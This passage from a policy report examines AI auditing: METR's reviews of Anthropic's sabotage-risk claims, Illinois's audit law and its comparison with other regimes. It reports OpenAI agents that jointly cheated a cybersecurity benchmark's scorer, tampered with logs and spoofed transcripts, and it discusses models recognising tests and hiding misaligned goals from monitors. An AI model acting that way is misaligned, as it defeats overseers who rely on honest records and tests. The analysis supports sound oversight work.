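| Question | Is the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low, as Anthropic argues? | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | How did the agents behave, reason and work together? |
| Access | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, written answers, calls with staff and one structured interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Work at OpenAI's premises, including on the agents' transcripts |
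| Duration | About ten weeks | Three weeks | Six days on site |
| Payment | No fee mentioned | No fee mentioned | None |
| Right to publish | After Anthropic checked for confidential material | After the same check, and Anthropic could veto publication | OpenAI could redact |
| Conclusion | Agrees with Anthropic | Agrees, but finds several supporting claims weak | The agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored |
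| Main limits | METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of training compute | The model may have recognised tests; little evidence on the upper limit of its abilities | Mostly one week of activity, which OpenAI had defined; some transcripts were spoofed |

An auditor's questions can lead a company to correct its own account, as happened in the pilot review. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

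METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a company of Anthropic's size, although METR was free to approach other employees privately.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an audit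 finished before release could not have used.

METR's other main objection was to the survey Anthropic mainly relied on to show that the model's abilities were limited. In the final results, none of the 16 employees surveyed believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Originally, three had called this likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt. Even without any pressure, zero out of 16 in a random sample would be consistent with up to 17% of staff holding the opposite view.

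Anthropic saw a draft of METR's review on 25 February and sent METR a revised risk report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. This could mean that the audit was useful or that it was negotiated, so METR published its reviews of both versions, which let readers see what changed. METR (2026) recommends starting with the review of the original version. METR had dropped some objections earlier because of private answers from Anthropic, and it marks where this happened.

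In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, again in an original and an updated version.

METR did the August investigation without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. METR found that within four hours they had developed a universal way to cheat on it. Over the following days they worked together on tricking the scoring software into accepting the cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their unsanctioned board, and 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. Auditors may therefore have to treat AI agents, as well as the company, as a possible source of false records.

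### The forecasts for 2026

None of these three engagements reached AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues had expected to be ready by midyear. METR's account of the Opus 4.6 review describes no staff interviews or attempts to repeat Anthropic's internal tests, and the OpenAI investigation lasted days instead of months. METR's pilot with four developers in February and March came closer to AAL-2 in depth of access.

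The forecast was about what would be feasible if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect secrets. AAL-2 may therefore be possible even if no one has done it. But with no published example of AAL-2 by December 2026, early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues also wrote in January that it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. About six months later, OpenAI's agents were tampering with evidence of their cheating. The agents were trying to fool scoring software, not a human auditor, so the forecast was arguably correct, but auditors may not have much time to prepare.

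Legislation has been less favourable to their hope of progress by the end of 2026 towards audits that the audited companies do not pay for. The Illinois law, enacted in July, lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

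The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to control how its staff share secrets with an evaluator, and a researcher who works with that evaluator may reasonably believe a conversation is allowed. Outsiders cannot judge the case without knowing what information was shared and what the policies allowed.

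The dispute does show why the terms of an audit should specify in advance what employees may tell the auditor. If employees have to guess what is permitted, their safest choice is to say nothing. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic let METR's team discuss the material with staff in a shared messaging channel and contact employees privately for interviews.

The Illinois law only partly solves this problem. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to deal with the matter. It does not list the outside auditor as a protected recipient.

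### Whom the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of such models have some duties under the Act but do not need an audit.

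The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encouraged thousands of users to harm themselves in separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition.

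The audit and framework duties in Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act begin on 1 January 2028. The framework is the document in which a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for both duties, while another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), dates "many" of the main duties to 2028. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from then on large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. A company that first qualifies later gets 90 days before its audit duty begins.

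### What the Illinois auditor must be, see and report

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of such models. The Act does not require a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not limit how many years an auditor may serve or how much of its income may come from one client, and it sets no waiting period for auditors who recently advised the developer.

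The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test models or interview staff. An auditor could argue that a model counts as necessary material, but a developer might disagree.

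The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the audited section of the Act
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages these
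- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

This list is better than what most certificates offer because readers can learn how the auditor reached the conclusion. It does not expressly include the auditor's fee or evidence the auditor requested but did not receive.

The Illinois Act requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses the redactions, which may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow. Even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted version. The Act does not require the auditor to assess the redactions publicly, as METR did with each of Anthropic's, including whether the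 hidden passage mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Without such an assessment, readers may not be able to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the audit's most serious finding.

### Compliance and safety

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits", while Latham & Watkins (2026) describe a compliance audit. The compliance label fits the Act's text better, because the auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of section 10, which include writing a framework, publishing it and following it. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the Act does not set any thresholds itself.

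Suppose a developer promises in its framework to use extra safeguards if a model at least doubles the share of novices who can complete a difficult step in making a pathogen. In tests, the model raises that share from 10% to 18%. The developer releases it without the extra safeguards, and the auditor correctly reports substantial compliance. A rival with a stricter threshold could fail its audit for releasing the same model without extra safeguards, as could also happen under ISO/IEC 42001.

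The penalties may make this worse. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to comply with its own framework counts as a violation, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less. The main restraint is publicity, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

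Section 10 gives the auditor one reason to look at the models themselves. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to examine the evidence behind a claim that a model cannot help with bioweapons. But a statement that the developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is exempt, even if it turns out to be wrong. The required audit does not cover section 15, which requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. An auditor has to look at how the framework deals with incidents, but not necessarily at whether the company reported every one to the state.

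### California, New York and the EU

Davis Wright Tremaine describe the three state laws as sharing the same core template. Illinois added the audit.

| Rules | Outside assessment of the developer | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No audit required | January 2027 |
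| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | Audits from January 2028 |
| EU, code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Since August 2025, for companies that sign |

Evaluations under the EU's code of practice come closer to testing whether a model is safe. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies that sign this chapter agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

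The EU code calls for an evaluation, and Illinois for an audit. An evaluator under the code might find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus, but not check whether the company follows its own release procedure, while an Illinois auditor might find no problems with the procedure but never test the model. A developer operating in both places could combine the two, but the Illinois auditor would need access to the European test results and permission to write about them.

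A federal audit may also replace the Illinois one. Developers can follow a federal law or guidance document instead if it requires audits at least as strict and the state designates it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

### Licensed verifiers and evaluators inside the labs

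The draft federal Great American AI Act and Virginia's SB 384 would both rely on licensed verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, in which a government decides how much risk is acceptable in a given area and private organisations work out how developers can efficiently stay below that level. This could supply the substantive standard that Illinois lacks. A government could also withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, though developers could still shop around among licensed verifiers if they were free to choose.

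Some lawmakers and scholars would also protect developers who submit to audits from certain lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off, because developers would lose a reason to prevent harm and the public would learn little.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

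Placing evaluators inside the labs would address a weakness of all three METR engagements, in which the outsiders arrived after the event or after the company had written its report. Brundage and colleagues point out that American regulators already embed inspectors at nuclear plants and the largest banks. One risk of embedding is that evaluators who work beside the same engineers every day may grow reluctant to criticise them. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also help. METR's review of Opus 4.6 took three weeks, so the longer period would leave time for follow-up questions and repeated tests, though hardly for the several months that AAL-2 requires.

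### Objections to compulsory audits

A law can require audits before enough auditors have been trained. People who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, and many still own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other team members hold them if they disclose it, because a total ban might leave too few experts. The small number of clients also threatens audit firms' independence. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, and an AI audit firm with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each.

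Auditors also risk being sued by much richer companies. A developer could blame a critical report for a fall in its share price, so a small auditor might rationally turn down the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, and training academics to do some of the audits. Illinois has allowed until 2028 for the supply of auditors to grow, but its Act does not fund any training.

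The lack of a settled standard is harder to fix with money. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the leading AI developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has issued a standard, AEF-1, that covers matters such as independence, access and disclosure. It can help a reader judge whether an evaluator worked under fair conditions, but two evaluators who follow it could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Writing stricter criteria now might lock in today's methods while the models change every few months.

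Even a careful audit can create false confidence. A newspaper could accurately summarise METR's review of Opus 4.6 as "outside experts agree risk is very low". Its readers would not learn that METR doubted Anthropic's ability to catch a model that was hiding its goals, or that the review did not cover misuse by terrorists. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud. Keeping audits voluntary would not solve this, because companies would still advertise the favourable ones.

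Critics also fear that the largest developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois bill. They may support it to burden competitors, or because they are already paying for safety work and want their rivals to have the same costs.

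The first explanation is less convincing for the Illinois law, which does not require an audit of a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue. Capture could more easily happen through the standards, if the auditors and the few companies that pay them decide together what counts as good practice. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an independent body to oversee the auditors, funded by several sources and with many board members from outside both industries. The Illinois Act creates no such body, and it lets developers include their own best practices in the frameworks that auditors will judge them against.
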